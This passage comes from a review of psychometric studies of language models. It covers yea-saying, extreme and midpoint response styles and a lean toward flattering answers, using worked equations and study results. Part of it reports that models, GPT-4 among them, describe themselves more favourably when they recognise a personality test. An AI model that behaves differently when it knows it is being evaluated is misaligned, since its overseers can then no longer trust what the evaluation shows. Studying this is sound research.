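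Every prompt included a persona, so the personas' exact share of the trait variance can't be calculated. They probably supplied most of it, since Serapio-García and colleagues designed the other variations to have parallel meanings. The 1,250 respondents are 50 personas, each with 25 versions of the instructions. The researchers considered this variation not random enough for a conventional factor analysis. Sühr and colleagues also found that GPT-4 separated forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items less well without the personas.

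Serapio-García and colleagues also checked the scores against behaviour. They had four models write social media posts and used separate software to rate the personality expressed in the text. The ratings correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. But the prompts for both tasks specified the same trait level, using words such as "extremely" before an adjective. A model that follows this instruction in both tasks will produce a high correlation even if it has no stable personality of its own.

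Two measures of reliability diverged sharply for the base version of PaLM 62B, one of the weaker models tested, which had no instruction training. Its Cronbach's alphas were between −0.55 and 0.67, but its McDonald's omega, which measures whether a scale's items reflect one common factor, was almost exactly 1 on every trait. A strong directional bias could explain this. If the model's preferred rating changed with the prompt, all its raw answers would rise and fall together, but recoding the reverse-keyed items would make half of the answers move in the opposite direction from the rest.

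### Consistent answers that don't match behaviour

A questionnaire written for models might measure traits that questionnaires written for humans miss. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote items about habits such as refusing too many requests and adding unwanted disclaimers. About half of the rating-scale items were reverse-keyed. The 25 models answered each item 30 times without a persona, and the answers formed five factors with alphas from 0.93 to 0.97.

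This need not contradict the finding that consistency disappears on balanced scales, because Contreras's alphas can't show whether trait or bias made the answers consistent. Contreras kept only 100 of the 240 rating-scale items, those clearly tied to a single factor, and aligned each by the direction it moved with the factor, rather than by its keying. If models differed mainly in yea-saying, forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items would move in the same direction, and this procedure would still produce a high alpha.

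Comparing self-reports with behaviour is more informative. Contreras collected 2,500 responses to ordinary user requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them on the same five characteristics. The average correlation between the models' self-reports and these ratings was only 0.09. Disagreement among the raters limits how high the correlations could go, but only to between 0.55 and 0.78, so it doesn't explain such a low figure. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but with only 25 models even that estimate is compatible with zero. For guardedness, meaning caution and readiness to refuse, the correlation was −0.14, although raters could reliably detect differences between the models.

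Contreras also wrote some items as short scenarios with four possible responses. The models' rankings on these scenarios were unrelated to their rankings on rating-scale items for the same characteristic, with an average correlation of −0.07. This could be due to response habits tied to the rating scale, or to differences between models' self-descriptions and their choices in concrete situations.

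### Differences that depend on content

Directional bias doesn't explain all the differences between models. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects from personality to emotion regulation. They calculated one score per questionnaire for each model, and the main dimension along which these scores varied together accounted for 47.1% of the variance.

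Models at one end of this dimension agreed more with some items, such as ones about emotional overwhelm, and less with others, such as ones about impulsivity, so the dimension is not pure yea-saying. To find out what distinguished the items, the researchers had three psychology interns rate 300 of them without seeing the models' answers. Models at the high end tended to agree more with statements about inner experience and less with socially desirable ones. GPT-5.4-Pro was at the low end and Cohere's small Command R7B was at the high end. The standard GPT-5.4 fell between them, so models from one developer can differ widely.

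So models seem to differ in how strongly they lean towards desirable answers. Balanced keying counts these differences as trait variance, which was the smaller share of the variance in Meyer and colleagues' results.

The link with inner experience, however, fits the earlier suggestion that some models look like nay-sayers because they avoid claiming feelings. If so, some of what Meyer and colleagues call bias would depend on the content of the items. Consistent with this, models' answers to items about imagery, inner speech and empathy differed less from one model to another when Plisiecki and colleagues told the models to answer as a typical human.

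Together, the six properties that the interns rated, including inner experience and desirability, accounted for only 22.1% of the differences in how items related to the main dimension. The researchers also built the questionnaire scores from the dominant pattern in each set of answers, without separating out directional bias. Yea-saying could therefore still contribute to the 47.1%.

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, did separate it out, using single words instead of statements about the self. Wulff is also one of the authors of the study of 56 models. Ten models with downloadable weights rated over 100,000 words on 14 characteristics, such as how concrete, funny or masculine a word is. Each model rated each word five times, which produced 74.9 million ratings. The researchers then divided every rating into parts:

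rating = overall average + consensus on the word + model's bias + model's own view of the word + noise

The repeated ratings make it possible to distinguish a model's own view of a word from noise, because the view should recur from one rating to the next. Consensus accounted for 32.1% of the variance and models' own views for 16.9%, which leaves 51% for bias and noise together. When Kriegmair and Wulff simulated ratings from models that had no views of their own, the same analysis attributed less than 0.04% of the variance to such views.

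The 16.9% is a share of all variation, including noise and the differences between words. The 10% to 19% that Meyer and colleagues attribute to traits is a share of the systematic differences between models, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But the 16.9% shows that models can differ consistently in how they judge content. If models' personality scores mostly reflect response bias, part of the reason may be that the questionnaires are poorly suited to them.

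Models' own views mattered most for whether a word seems masculine or feminine (34.0%) and least for whether it is positive or negative (4.8%). Models that agree this closely about which words are positive may also agree about which answers look good. If so, they would largely share a bias toward those answers, and it would hardly show up in comparisons between models.

The method removes only a constant shift, so other response styles can still be mistaken for a model's own view. A model that answers 1 and 7 where others answer 2 and 6 would rate some words higher than the consensus and others lower, even if it agreed with the other models about every word. Extreme responding can't explain the whole 16.9%, because a model's deviations on one characteristic were 1.7 to 3.4 times as predictable from its own deviations on the others as from those of other models. If models differed only in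 how extreme their answers were, their deviations would all follow the same consensus, and other models' deviations would predict a model's about as well as its own did.

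## Do models prefer the ends or the middle of the scale?

Language models that simulate survey respondents choose the ends of the scale far less often than people do, and the middle far more often. When models answer for themselves, there is less evidence and the results are more mixed. Some models keep to the middle on questions about values, while GPT-5 must have chosen an endpoint for most of the conscientiousness items it answered. Both tendencies change how flattering a score looks, and balanced keying doesn't remove either.

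### Counting endpoints and midpoints

Researchers usually measure a preference for the ends or the middle of the scale with three statistics. The endpoint share is the proportion of answers at the lowest or highest option, and the midpoint share is the proportion at the middle option. The within-respondent spread is the standard deviation of one respondent's answers across all items.

Suppose one respondent answers five items on a five-point scale with 1, 3, 5, 5 and 2, and another answers 2, 3, 4, 4 and 2. Both choose the midpoint on the second item and fall on the same side of it on the other four. The first has an endpoint share of 60% and a spread of 1.6, while the second has an endpoint share of 0% and a spread of 0.9. Both have a midpoint share of 20%, so avoiding the ends doesn't always mean choosing the middle more often.

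These measures also depend on what the items ask. A very conscientious person should strongly agree with many items about diligence, so a high endpoint share suggests a response style only if it recurs across unrelated subjects. The spread also depends on the mix of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. Someone who averages 4.5 on forward-keyed items and 1.5 on reverse-keyed ones has a spread of at least 1.5 on a balanced scale, but could have a much smaller one if all the items were forward-keyed.

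The rate of endpoint answers also depends on the length of the scale. A respondent who picks options at random will choose an endpoint 40% of the time on a five-point scale, 29% on a seven-point scale and 18% on an eleven-point scale. It is therefore safest to compare models with people who answered the same items on the same scale.

### How a small lean becomes a large one

Acquiescence adds a constant to every answer, whereas extreme responding multiplies the answer's distance from the midpoint. The earlier equation can include this with a stretching factor c:

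answer = m + c·k(θ + g·s − m) + b + noise

As before, m is the midpoint, k the keying sign, θ the trait level, g·s the desirable lean and b the directional bias. A value of c above 1 means extreme responding, and a value below 1 means the respondent stays close to the middle. Averaging the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed answers separately now gives:

trait estimate = m + c(θ + g·s − m)

bias estimate = b

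The factor c stays in the trait estimate and doesn't appear in the bias estimate. For example, take three respondents with a true level of 3 on a desirable trait, a desirable lean of 0.5 points and no acquiescence:

| Respondent | c | Forward average | Reverse average | Trait estimate | Bias estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme or midpoint style | 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Extreme responding | 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
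| Midpoint responding | 0.2 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 0 |

With whole-number answers, the first respondent might alternate between 3 and 4 on the forward-keyed items. Doubling each answer's distance from the midpoint turns each 4 into a 5 and leaves each 3 unchanged, which raises the average to 4. The second respondent looks clearly self-flattering and the third almost neutral, although all three have the same lean.

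Stretching leaves a score of exactly 3 unchanged, whatever the value of c, but raises scores above that midpoint and lowers those below it. It can therefore make someone with slightly favourable scores look much more virtuous and much calmer at once, which yea-saying can't do on balanced scales.

Extreme responding applied to an average human profile can't fully account for GPT-5's scores. Its average conscientiousness score was about three times as far from the midpoint as the human average. Moving the human neuroticism average of 3.04 away from the midpoint by the same factor would give 3.12, but GPT-5 scored 2.11.

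Extreme responding also affects the forward-reverse correlation. If several models lean equally toward a trait but differ in how extremely they respond (c), those with a larger c have higher forward averages and lower reverse averages. In the correlation test, these differences look like trait differences. The bias shares that Meyer and colleagues calculated therefore cover only directional bias, and some of the remainder could be extreme responding.

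### Simulated employees avoid the endpoints

The most detailed figures come from *Plausible but Not Valid*, the August 2026 audit in which 37 models answered the Lithuanian work survey in the role of real employees. On average, the models chose endpoints in about 5% of answers, compared with 27% for people, and midpoints in 38%, compared with 21% for people. The within-respondent spread was 0.79 points for the models and 1.19 for people.

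All 37 models differed from people in the same direction on all three measures. Acquiescence was a smaller and less consistent problem, averaging 0.24 human standard deviations above the human level and ranging from −0.54 for Claude Sonnet 5 to +1.26 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. All six Claude models agreed less than people did.

The simulated employees' average answer was also about half a point lower than the real employees' average. A pull towards the middle would lower the average if the real employees mostly answered above the midpoint. On items about good work, this pull would also make the simulated employees look more modest.

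A model's average on a single item can be close to the human average even when the model rarely chooses the ends of the scale. On "I don't like changes", eight of 30 employees chose 1, the strongest disagreement. GPT-5.4-mini, answering repeatedly for the same group, chose 2 in 552 of 560 answers. Its average was 1.99, and the human average was 2.07.

Telling the models to use the full scale helped only a little. The standard prompt already did so, and also told them not to adjust for social desirability, because several models had settled on the middle option in pilot runs. The researchers gave six of the models a stronger instruction to use the extremes and vary their answers like a real person. This raised the endpoint share from 4% to 10% and the spread from 0.82 to 0.99, both still well below the human figures. Acquiescence also rose, from 0.21 to 0.33 human standard deviations. Showing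 the models the full answers of three real employees had almost no effect.

In their October study of the same survey, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė report that the share of answers at the ends of the scale was 0.270 for people and 0.024 for GPT-5.4-mini. The median across 47 text-writing models was 0.03. Models released after the first audit tended to give even less varied answers than older ones, but the difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The researchers suggest that training models to be assistants may favour moderate answers, but they didn't test this.

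For the decision models, part of the problem comes from averaging the options, weighted by their probabilities, and rounding the result to get one answer. Suppose a model gives the options 1 to 5 probabilities of 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 25%. The average is 3.45, which rounds to the midpoint, although the most likely option is 4. Drawing an answer at random from these probabilities would produce an endpoint 35% of the time. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė drew answers this way, the match with the human answer distributions rose from 0.59–0.78 to 0.83–0.96, where 1 is a perfect match.

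All these figures concern simulated respondents, and avoiding the endpoints makes sense in a simulation. A short profile gives little information about how a particular employee will answer. If half of all similar employees would choose 3 and half would choose 5, an answer of 4 is never off by more than a point. Many such cautious predictions produce a sample with too few extreme answers. A model describing itself doesn't face the same problem, so these results can't show that default self-reports also avoid the endpoints.

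### When models answer for themselves

Some models favour the middle of the scale without a persona. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put European Social Survey questions to ten commercial models, 20 times each, with no persona or system prompt. The questions covered topics such as trust, climate change, gender equality and personal values. Mistral Large often chose middle options, as did at least one Claude model (Opus 4.7 according to the main text, though an appendix suggests Opus 4.6).

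The study's purpose was to find out whose values the models share, so it compared each model's most common answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. For each question, the alignment score is:

alignment = 1 − distance between the two answers / number of options

On a five-point scale, a person who answers 4 has the same alignment, 0.8, with a model that answers 3 (neutral) as with one that answers 5 (strong agreement). A model that always answers 3 scores at least 0.6 with everyone, while one that answers 5 scores 0.2 with a person who answers 1.

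People's response styles also affect the score. Suppose two people hold the same opinions, but one answers with 2s and 4s and the other with 1s and 5s. A model that always answers 3 scores 0.8 with the first and 0.6 with the second. If members of one social group answer more emphatically than others, the model will seem to share that group's values less.

Favouring the middle of the scale may have affected the comparison between models. The three models named as doing so also had the highest average alignment scores, at 0.745 for Opus 4.7, 0.708 for Mistral Large and 0.703 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 scored 0.581. Part of the three models' lead could come from middling answers being safe rather than from shared values. Consistent with this, Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large aligned clearly less with people who gave more extreme answers.

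To check whether response style could explain their main findings, Wightman and colleagues calculated scores for an imaginary model that always answers at the exact centre of the scale. The real models aligned more closely with richer and better-educated people, but the imaginary model didn't show the same pattern across social groups. The researchers conclude that extreme answering doesn't explain their main findings, though it may have influenced the results for some groups.

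Unlike these models, GPT-5 chose endpoints on most of the conscientiousness items in a personality questionnaire. People in the Lithuanian survey did so on about a quarter of their items. GPT-5 averaged 4.69 on conscientiousness, and each answer is a whole number from 1 to 5, so at least 69% of its recoded answers must have been 5. A recoded 5 is always an endpoint of the original scale.

The comparison is rough because the questions differ and a very conscientious respondent should choose many endpoints on conscientiousness items. Still, it shows that the simulation results don't carry over to every self-report. Models may also choose endpoints more often for ordinary virtues than for contested social questions, but testing that would require giving the same models both kinds of item.

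### Does a neutral answer mean "no answer"?

A model might choose the middle option because it has no opinion, because the answer depends on circumstances or because it is avoiding the question. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) cites research in which people chose the middle category both when they moderately agreed and when they were undecided. It concludes that a middle category does not replace an option to decline to answer.

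Models that refuse less can still favour the middle of the scale. In the European study, Opus 4.7 had the highest rate of refusals and invalid answers among the ten models, at 20.8%. Mistral Large had the lowest, at 0.8%, yet it also favoured the middle. It might be giving neutral answers instead of refusing, but the ratings alone aren't enough to tell.

Models often choose a neutral option when they have one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models for their preferences and also let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". They gave one of these two answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. The models were choosing between alternatives, not rating their own traits, and "Depends" is often a sensible answer to a moral question. Still, forcing a choice between two sides would have hidden these neutral answers, so a definite answer in that format may not reflect a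 definite preference.

The instructions may also discourage neutral answers. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026), which examines how prompts influence psychological tests of language models, varies the names, range and labels of the options. One of its instructions includes the sentence "If unsure, make your best guess." A model that follows this instruction may be less likely to use the middle option to mean "I don't know".

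Labelling only some points on a scale could create false peaks in the answers at those points. The original version of a seven-point scale on utilitarian ethics mentions only 1, 4 and 7, the endpoints and the midpoint. Because language models are sensitive to which options a prompt mentions, *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) lists all seven numbers. It also reverses the meaning of the numbers in some prompts and averages the results. Averaging cancels a preference for high or low numbers, but not extreme or midpoint responding. A respondent who exaggerates agreement to 7 on the normal scale will exaggerate it to 1 on the reversed scale, and both mean "strongly agree".

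Scales with an even number of options have no midpoint. The European survey uses six-point scales for 21 questions that describe a person and ask how similar the respondent is, from 1 ("very much like me") to 6 ("not like me at all"). A respondent who wants to stay neutral has to choose 3 or 4. Always choosing 3 will make the respondent seem to identify slightly with every description, which looks like mild acquiescence.

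The effect of scale length is harder to isolate. In the August audit, the models matched the human answers least closely on the seven-point items, but those items all came from one questionnaire about work engagement. The subject could have caused the difference as easily as the extra options.

### Splitting one answer into three decisions

An item-response tree separates the direction of an answer from its strength. The psychologist Ulf Böckenholt proposed a model of this kind in 2012 to distinguish a trait from extreme and midpoint responding. It treats a rating on a five-point scale as the result of up to three yes-or-no decisions:

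| Answer | Neutral? | Agree? | Extreme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | – | – |
| 4 | No | Yes | No |
| 5 | No | Yes | Yes |

An answer of 3 ends the process at the first decision. For the other answers, the second decision sets the side of the scale and the third sets the strength. The probability of a 5 is the product of the probabilities along its path:

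P(5) = P(not neutral) × P(agree, if not neutral) × P(extreme, if agreeing)

In the basic version, the first decision depends on the respondent's midpoint tendency, the second on the trait and the third on the extreme tendency. Each item also has its own thresholds, because some statements are easier to agree with than others.

Suppose a respondent is neutral on 20% of forward-keyed items and agrees with 75% of the rest. If half of the non-neutral answers are extreme, the average rating is 3.6. It rises to 3.76 if 90% are extreme and falls to 3.44 if 10% are. The trait influences only the second decision, whether to agree, and the probability of agreeing is 75% in all three cases, so the tree attributes the difference in ratings to style.

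Researchers need many items, and answers that vary at each decision, to estimate these tendencies, which is a problem for models that almost never choose endpoints. In the October study, the share of GPT-6 Luna's written answers that were endpoints rounded to zero, so there is almost no data on when it would answer strongly. Repeating the questionnaire doesn't help if the model gives the same answers every time.

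Option probabilities can partly solve this because they cover every path through the tree, not just the one taken by a single written answer. In the earlier example, with probabilities of 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 25%, the probability of a neutral answer is 20%. The probability of agreeing, given a non-neutral answer, is 55/80, or 69%. If the model agrees, the probability of choosing the endpoint is 25/55, or 45%.

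The items must also cover varied subjects and include both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements. If they all measure one trait, a respondent very high in that trait will choose many endpoints, and the tree's estimate of extreme response style may partly reflect the strength of the trait. If they are all forward-keyed, the trait can't be separated from yea-saying in the second decision. Plieninger and Heck's mixture model, described earlier, extends Böckenholt's tree by adding a tendency to agree regardless of content.

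Even with good data, the reason for a neutral answer can't be inferred from the first decision, because a model that avoids the question and a model with a moderate view both choose 3.

### Extreme answers can be self-presentation

The tree treats the strength of an answer as a response style, but respondents may choose it to look good. A job applicant who agrees with "I finish what I start" may tick "strongly agree" because a milder answer would seem half-hearted. Another applicant may avoid the endpoints for fear of sounding boastful. The psychologist Cornelius König and colleagues have studied both tactics as ways of faking a personality test.

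If extreme answers are part of self-presentation, correcting for them also removes some of the exaggeration. Suppose an applicant would honestly answer 4 to every item about diligence but answers 5 to get the job. In the tree, both answers count as agreement, and only the third decision differs. A researcher who corrects for extreme responding would then miss all of this exaggeration.

Answers near the middle of the scale can also make a model look good. On a divisive political question, a model may seem fairer if it stays neutral, and its developer may have trained it to do so. The earlier equations don't allow for a desirable midpoint because they assume that one side of the scale always looks better.

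One way to separate a habit of choosing endpoints from self-presentation is to compare items on which a strong answer would be flattering with items on which it wouldn't. The second group could include items about excitement seeking, which the students in Bäckström and Björklund's study rated as neutral. A model that chooses endpoints equally often for excitement seeking and diligence probably has a general tendency to answer in extremes. A model that chooses them mainly for diligence, and always on the flattering side, may be presenting itself favourably, or it may really be very diligent.

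## Does the flattering lean remain once response styles are removed?

Yea-saying and extreme responding explain only part of the favourable picture that language models give of themselves. The best-known evidence for a separate lean towards desirable answers is a 2024 experiment by Salecha and colleagues, in which models described themselves more favourably when they could recognise that they were taking a personality test. Later studies found a similar shift on health questionnaires and after training. They also suggest a rival explanation, that a model looks calm because it denies having human experiences such as worrying.

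### GPT-4 in batches of 1 to 20

Salecha and colleagues gave GPT-4 their 100 Big Five items in batches of 1 to 20 and ran 30 trials. A single item gives few clues about its purpose, while 20 items together are easy to recognise as a personality test.

When GPT-4 answered 20 items at a time instead of one, its scores on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness rose by about 0.75 points, or 1.22 human standard deviations. Its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02, or 1.10 standard deviations. A rise of 1.22 standard deviations would move an average person above about 89% of people. Johannes Eichstaedt, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI that effects of this size never occur in humans.

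Paraphrasing the items made little difference, so GPT-4 wasn't just repeating answers it had memorised for the exact wording. The order of the items and the randomness of the model's output hardly mattered either. Seven other models also moved towards desirable answers, by very different amounts:

| Model | Average change from 1 to 10 items per batch | In human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
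| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Within each family, the larger or newer model moved further, which suggested that the bias was growing. But these models all date from 2024 or earlier, and scores from later ones are mixed. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, average conscientiousness was 4.06 for GPT-3.5, 4.12 for GPT-4o and 4.69 for GPT-5. Extraversion fell from 3.78 to 3.15 and then 3.10, and neuroticism stayed close to 2.

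### What recognising the test might change

Salecha and colleagues think the models respond to signs that someone is evaluating them. The scores of models that were worse at recognising the questionnaire tended to shift less. Shown five items, PaLM 2 identified them as part of a personality survey 55% of the time and GPT-3.5 45% of the time, compared with over 90% for GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. The relationship is loose, though, since Claude 3 Haiku's scores shifted less than those of PaLM 2 or GPT-3.5.

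A more direct test gave GPT-4 one item at a time and stated in the prompt that the item came from a Big Five personality survey. GPT-4's answers shifted about as much as when it saw five items at a time. This helps rule out other effects of long prompts. In a batch of 20, for example, a model might exaggerate a small initial lean by keeping its later answers consistent with its earlier ones, which cannot happen with a single item.

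A model that recognises the test might try to make a good impression, or it might switch from answering as an AI to answering as a human test-taker. If GPT-4 had switched to playing an average person, its neuroticism score should have risen slightly from 2.87, since people averaged 3.04 in the comparison sample quoted at the start. Instead, it fell to 2.02. The comparison is rough because the two questionnaires differ, but the gap is large. GPT-4 might instead have been playing an unusually well-adjusted person, which is hard to distinguish from flattering itself.

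### Could yea-saying explain the shift?

A constant tendency to agree can't explain a difference in the flattering lean between batches of 1 and batches of 20 questions. If yea-saying adds half a point to every answer in both, it cancels out when the researcher subtracts one average from the other. Yea-saying can affect the difference only if it grows with the size of the batch.

Salecha and colleagues tested for this by rewriting the questionnaire in two ways. In one version every item was positively coded. In the other every item was reversed, using negations. They then measured how far GPT-4's scores moved towards the desirable ends as the batches grew:

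| Version | Shift in points | In human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard mix of items | 0.81 | 1.22 |
| All positively coded | 0.76 | 1.15 |
| All reversed | 0.37 | 0.54 |

They concluded that acquiescence can't account for the whole effect, because a substantial shift remained when all the items were reversed. The published averages also allow a stricter test. Let Δs be the growth in the desirable lean between small and large batches, Δb the growth in yea-saying, and p the share of reversed items. If the two simply add up, the shift on a desirable trait is:

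shift = Δs + (1 − 2p)Δb

The shift is therefore Δs + Δb when no items are reversed and Δs − Δb when all of them are. Setting these equal to 0.76 and 0.37 gives a Δs of about 0.57 and a Δb of about 0.20. An evenly mixed questionnaire should show a shift of 0.57, and no mixture should go above 0.76, but the standard version showed 0.81.

The gap between 0.81 and 0.76 is small, and Salecha and colleagues treated it as no real difference. But the standard version was also well above 0.57, which is stronger evidence against the idea that yea-saying increased with batch size.

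Neuroticism complicates this calculation because agreeing that one worries is unflattering. If the all-positive version included such items, agreement looked good on only four of its five traits, and a standard version on which agreement looked good more often could show a larger shift. But for the shift to reach 0.81, agreement would have to look good on about 88% of the standard items, assuming equal numbers of items per trait. The true figure is probably closer to half, because 40% to 60% of each trait's items are reverse-keyed on the related 300-item questionnaire.

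The numbers fit better if GPT-4 responded too weakly to negated sentences, the problem described earlier in base models. The shift on the all-reversed version was about half that on the all-positive one, as expected if negation halved the strength of every answer. The standard version would be largely unaffected if most of its reverse-keyed items use opposite wording, such as "I keep my cool", instead of a negation. Negated statements may also be less flattering to accept or reject, since "I do not insult people" is a weaker claim to virtue than "I treat people kindly".

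Salecha and colleagues suggest reversing items as a simple remedy because it cut the bias roughly in half. But if the bias shrank only because GPT-4 answered negated items less clearly, reversing items made the questionnaire less sensitive without making the model less flattering. It would also have shrunk a true difference in personality by the same proportion.

GPT-4's shift toward desirable answers is therefore about 0.57 points if yea-saying grew alongside it, and close to 0.8 if negation muted the answers. Even the all-reversed version alone gives a shift of 0.37 points, more than half a human standard deviation. The rewording test covered only GPT-4, so these figures can't be carried over to other models.

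### Could more extreme answers explain it?

Larger batches might also have made GPT-4 answer more emphatically. As the earlier equations showed, this would multiply each trait's distance from the midpoint by the same factor. For neuroticism, the distance grew from 0.13 to 0.98 points, a factor of about 7.5. The same factor would raise the other four traits by 0.75 points on average only if their starting average were about 3.1.

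Extreme responding alone could not plausibly multiply the score's distance from the midpoint by 7.5 when all answers are whole numbers. It can only move a 2 to a 1 or a 4 to a 5, and it leaves a neutral 3 where it is. If GPT-4 had made every such move, the distance would normally have doubled at most, lowering neuroticism from 2.87 to 2.74. The rest of the fall to 2.02 must have come from answers that moved away from 3 or crossed to the other side of it.

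A more serious alternative explanation is that GPT-4 moved away from neutral answers. It might have answered 3 to many isolated items because it had too little context, and then chosen a side once it recognised the questionnaire. In that case, the larger batches revealed a real lean that the neutral answers had hidden, since a model without one would have moved to both sides about equally.

Health questionnaires provide a clearer test because the models' answers did change sides. O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, asked four models to answer as a random member of the public. Each model completed four questionnaires 100 times with every item in a separate request, and 100 times with all the items together. The ranges below cover the four models' average scores:

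| Questionnaire | Items alone | Items together | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (0–21, lower is better) | 13.0–15.8 | 7.6–10.1 | About 3 |
| Depression (0–27, lower is better) | 13.5–17.5 | 5.6–11.2 | About 3 |
| Alcohol use (lower is better) | 2.5–13.1 | 2.7–10.3 | 3.8 |
| Healthy lifestyle (0–100, higher is better) | 59.6–64.4 | 70.8–75.2 | 73.9 |

In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the score became significantly more desirable when the items appeared together. Both exceptions concerned alcohol. GPT-4o's score hardly changed, and GPT-4o mini's rose from 2.5 to 5.2, which indicates more drinking.

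All four models scored above the anxiety questionnaire's midpoint of 10.5 with isolated items and below it with the full questionnaire. Neither response style can produce this change, because extreme responding moves a score further from the midpoint on the same side, and midpoint responding moves it closer without crossing. Neither style explains the depression scores either. GPT-4o started exactly at the midpoint of 13.5, where neither style would have moved it, and fell to 7.3.

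A general preference for lower numbers would explain the better scores for anxiety, depression and alcohol, but it should have lowered the lifestyle scores, which rose in all four models. This assumes that higher-numbered answers to the lifestyle items raise the total score.

However, the desirable shift was not necessarily a distortion. In 15 of the 16 combinations, it also brought the score closer to the human average. With isolated items, the simulated members of the public scored in the moderate to severe range for anxiety on average, unlike real members of the public. O'Malley used the human averages only as a rough guide because the samples aren't strictly comparable, but some of the differences are large. Presenting the full questionnaire may have helped the models simulate ordinary people.

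The same doubt applies to Salecha and colleagues' experiment. GPT-4's answers changed with batch size, which shows that they depend on context. The change doesn't show whether the answers to isolated items describe the model better than the answers to larger batches.

### What training adds

Comparing a model before and after it is trained to follow instructions avoids the question of batch size. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families and made this comparison for some of them. The instruction-trained versions scored systematically higher on socially desirable traits than the base versions.

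Yea-saying could have contributed to the flattering lean if most of the items on desirable traits are forward-keyed and training made the models agree more readily. But training reduced the average yes-no bias in Bhatt and Ivanova's tests. Those tests used factual questions and short stories, though, instead of personality items.

Training could also move the scores by teaching a model to answer questionnaires. A base model that chooses almost at random will score near the midpoint on every trait, and its scores will move away from the midpoint once it responds to the content of the items. That alone doesn't explain why the scores move in the desirable direction.

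Developers train models to be polite, careful and helpful. If the training works, a higher agreeableness score may accurately reflect changed behaviour. Eichstaedt suspects that the flattering lean he and his colleagues found came from human feedback during training, together with examples of human behaviour in the training text. He points out that nobody trained the models to answer personality tests in this way.

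Zierahn and colleagues also found that differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. For example, if the scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the part due to differences between models would have a standard deviation of about 0.09. This result is compatible with a lean shared by most models.

Four of the five traits were also nearly indistinguishable from one another when compared across models, with correlations of at least 0.92. A desirable lean that varies in strength could cause this, because a model with a stronger lean scores higher on several desirable traits at once. Yea-saying on forward-keyed scales could also cause it. As with GPT-5's profile, neuroticism could help separate these explanations, because on forward-keyed items a desirable lean lowers the neuroticism score and yea-saying raises it.

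### When a model denies having human experiences

Zierahn and colleagues found that the original human questionnaires didn't have sufficient content validity for language models, meaning their items weren't suitable for describing models. Items adapted for models could reach an acceptable level. Many of the original items describe feelings, bodily sensations or a social life, which is probably part of the problem. A model may reject such items because it doesn't claim to have these experiences, rather than because it is disagreeable, modest or calm.

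How this affects a score depends on which items describe experiences. Let e be the number of points by which a model lowers its answer to such an item. Let H(F) be the share of forward-keyed items that describe experiences, and H(R) the share of reverse-keyed ones. With θ for the trait level and b for the directional bias, as before, the estimates from balanced keying become:

trait estimate = θ − e[H(F) − H(R)]/2

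bias estimate = b − e[H(F) + H(R)]/2

Suppose that all the forward-keyed items on a neuroticism scale and half of the reverse-keyed ones describe feelings, and that the model lowers its answer to each of these items by 1 point. The bias estimate falls by 0.75, so the model looks like a nay-sayer. The trait estimate falls by 0.25, so the model also looks slightly calmer. On a scale with only forward-keyed items, such as a list of symptoms, the score falls by the full point and the model looks very calm.

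On a desirable trait, the same denials can make a model look modest. A model that rejects "Other people's grief moves me" will seem less compassionate, even if it responds kindly to grieving users. Four statements show how this pattern differs from a desirable lean and from general nay-saying:

| Item | Desirable lean | Denying human experience | Nay-saying |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I worry about things" | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree |
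| "Other people's grief moves me" | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| "I finish what I start" | Agree | No clear effect | Disagree |
| "I leave jobs half done" | Disagree | No clear effect | Disagree |

All three tendencies lead to disagreement with the item about worry, so it is hard to tell from a low neuroticism score which one produced it. Denying experience could have contributed to GPT-5's neuroticism score of 2.11, but it can't easily explain the model's 4.69 on conscientiousness, which mostly concerns behaviour such as finishing tasks.

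The best evidence that models differ in this respect comes from Plisiecki and colleagues, who call the main dimension along which their 50 models differ the "Pinocchio dimension". They used a neutral prompt, a prompt that asked for a typical human's answers, and a prompt that asked the model to answer as itself, using functional counterparts of human experiences.

The models failed to give a usable number 7.1% of the time with the neutral prompt, 3.1% when they simulated a human and 3.3% when they could refer to functional counterparts. Some of the missing answers may be formatting errors, but the drop suggests that the models tended to avoid claiming human experiences as their own. A model with this tendency that has to give a number might choose "strongly disagree".

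Plisiecki and colleagues also scored each model's neutral answers to items on which models differed less when simulating a human, such as those about inner speech. They gave more weight to items where the differences between models shrank more. This score correlated at 0.86 with the model's position on the main dimension, which fits the idea that models differ in how readily they claim experiences. But a general tendency to choose high numbers could also raise the score, so the correlation doesn't rule out yea-saying.

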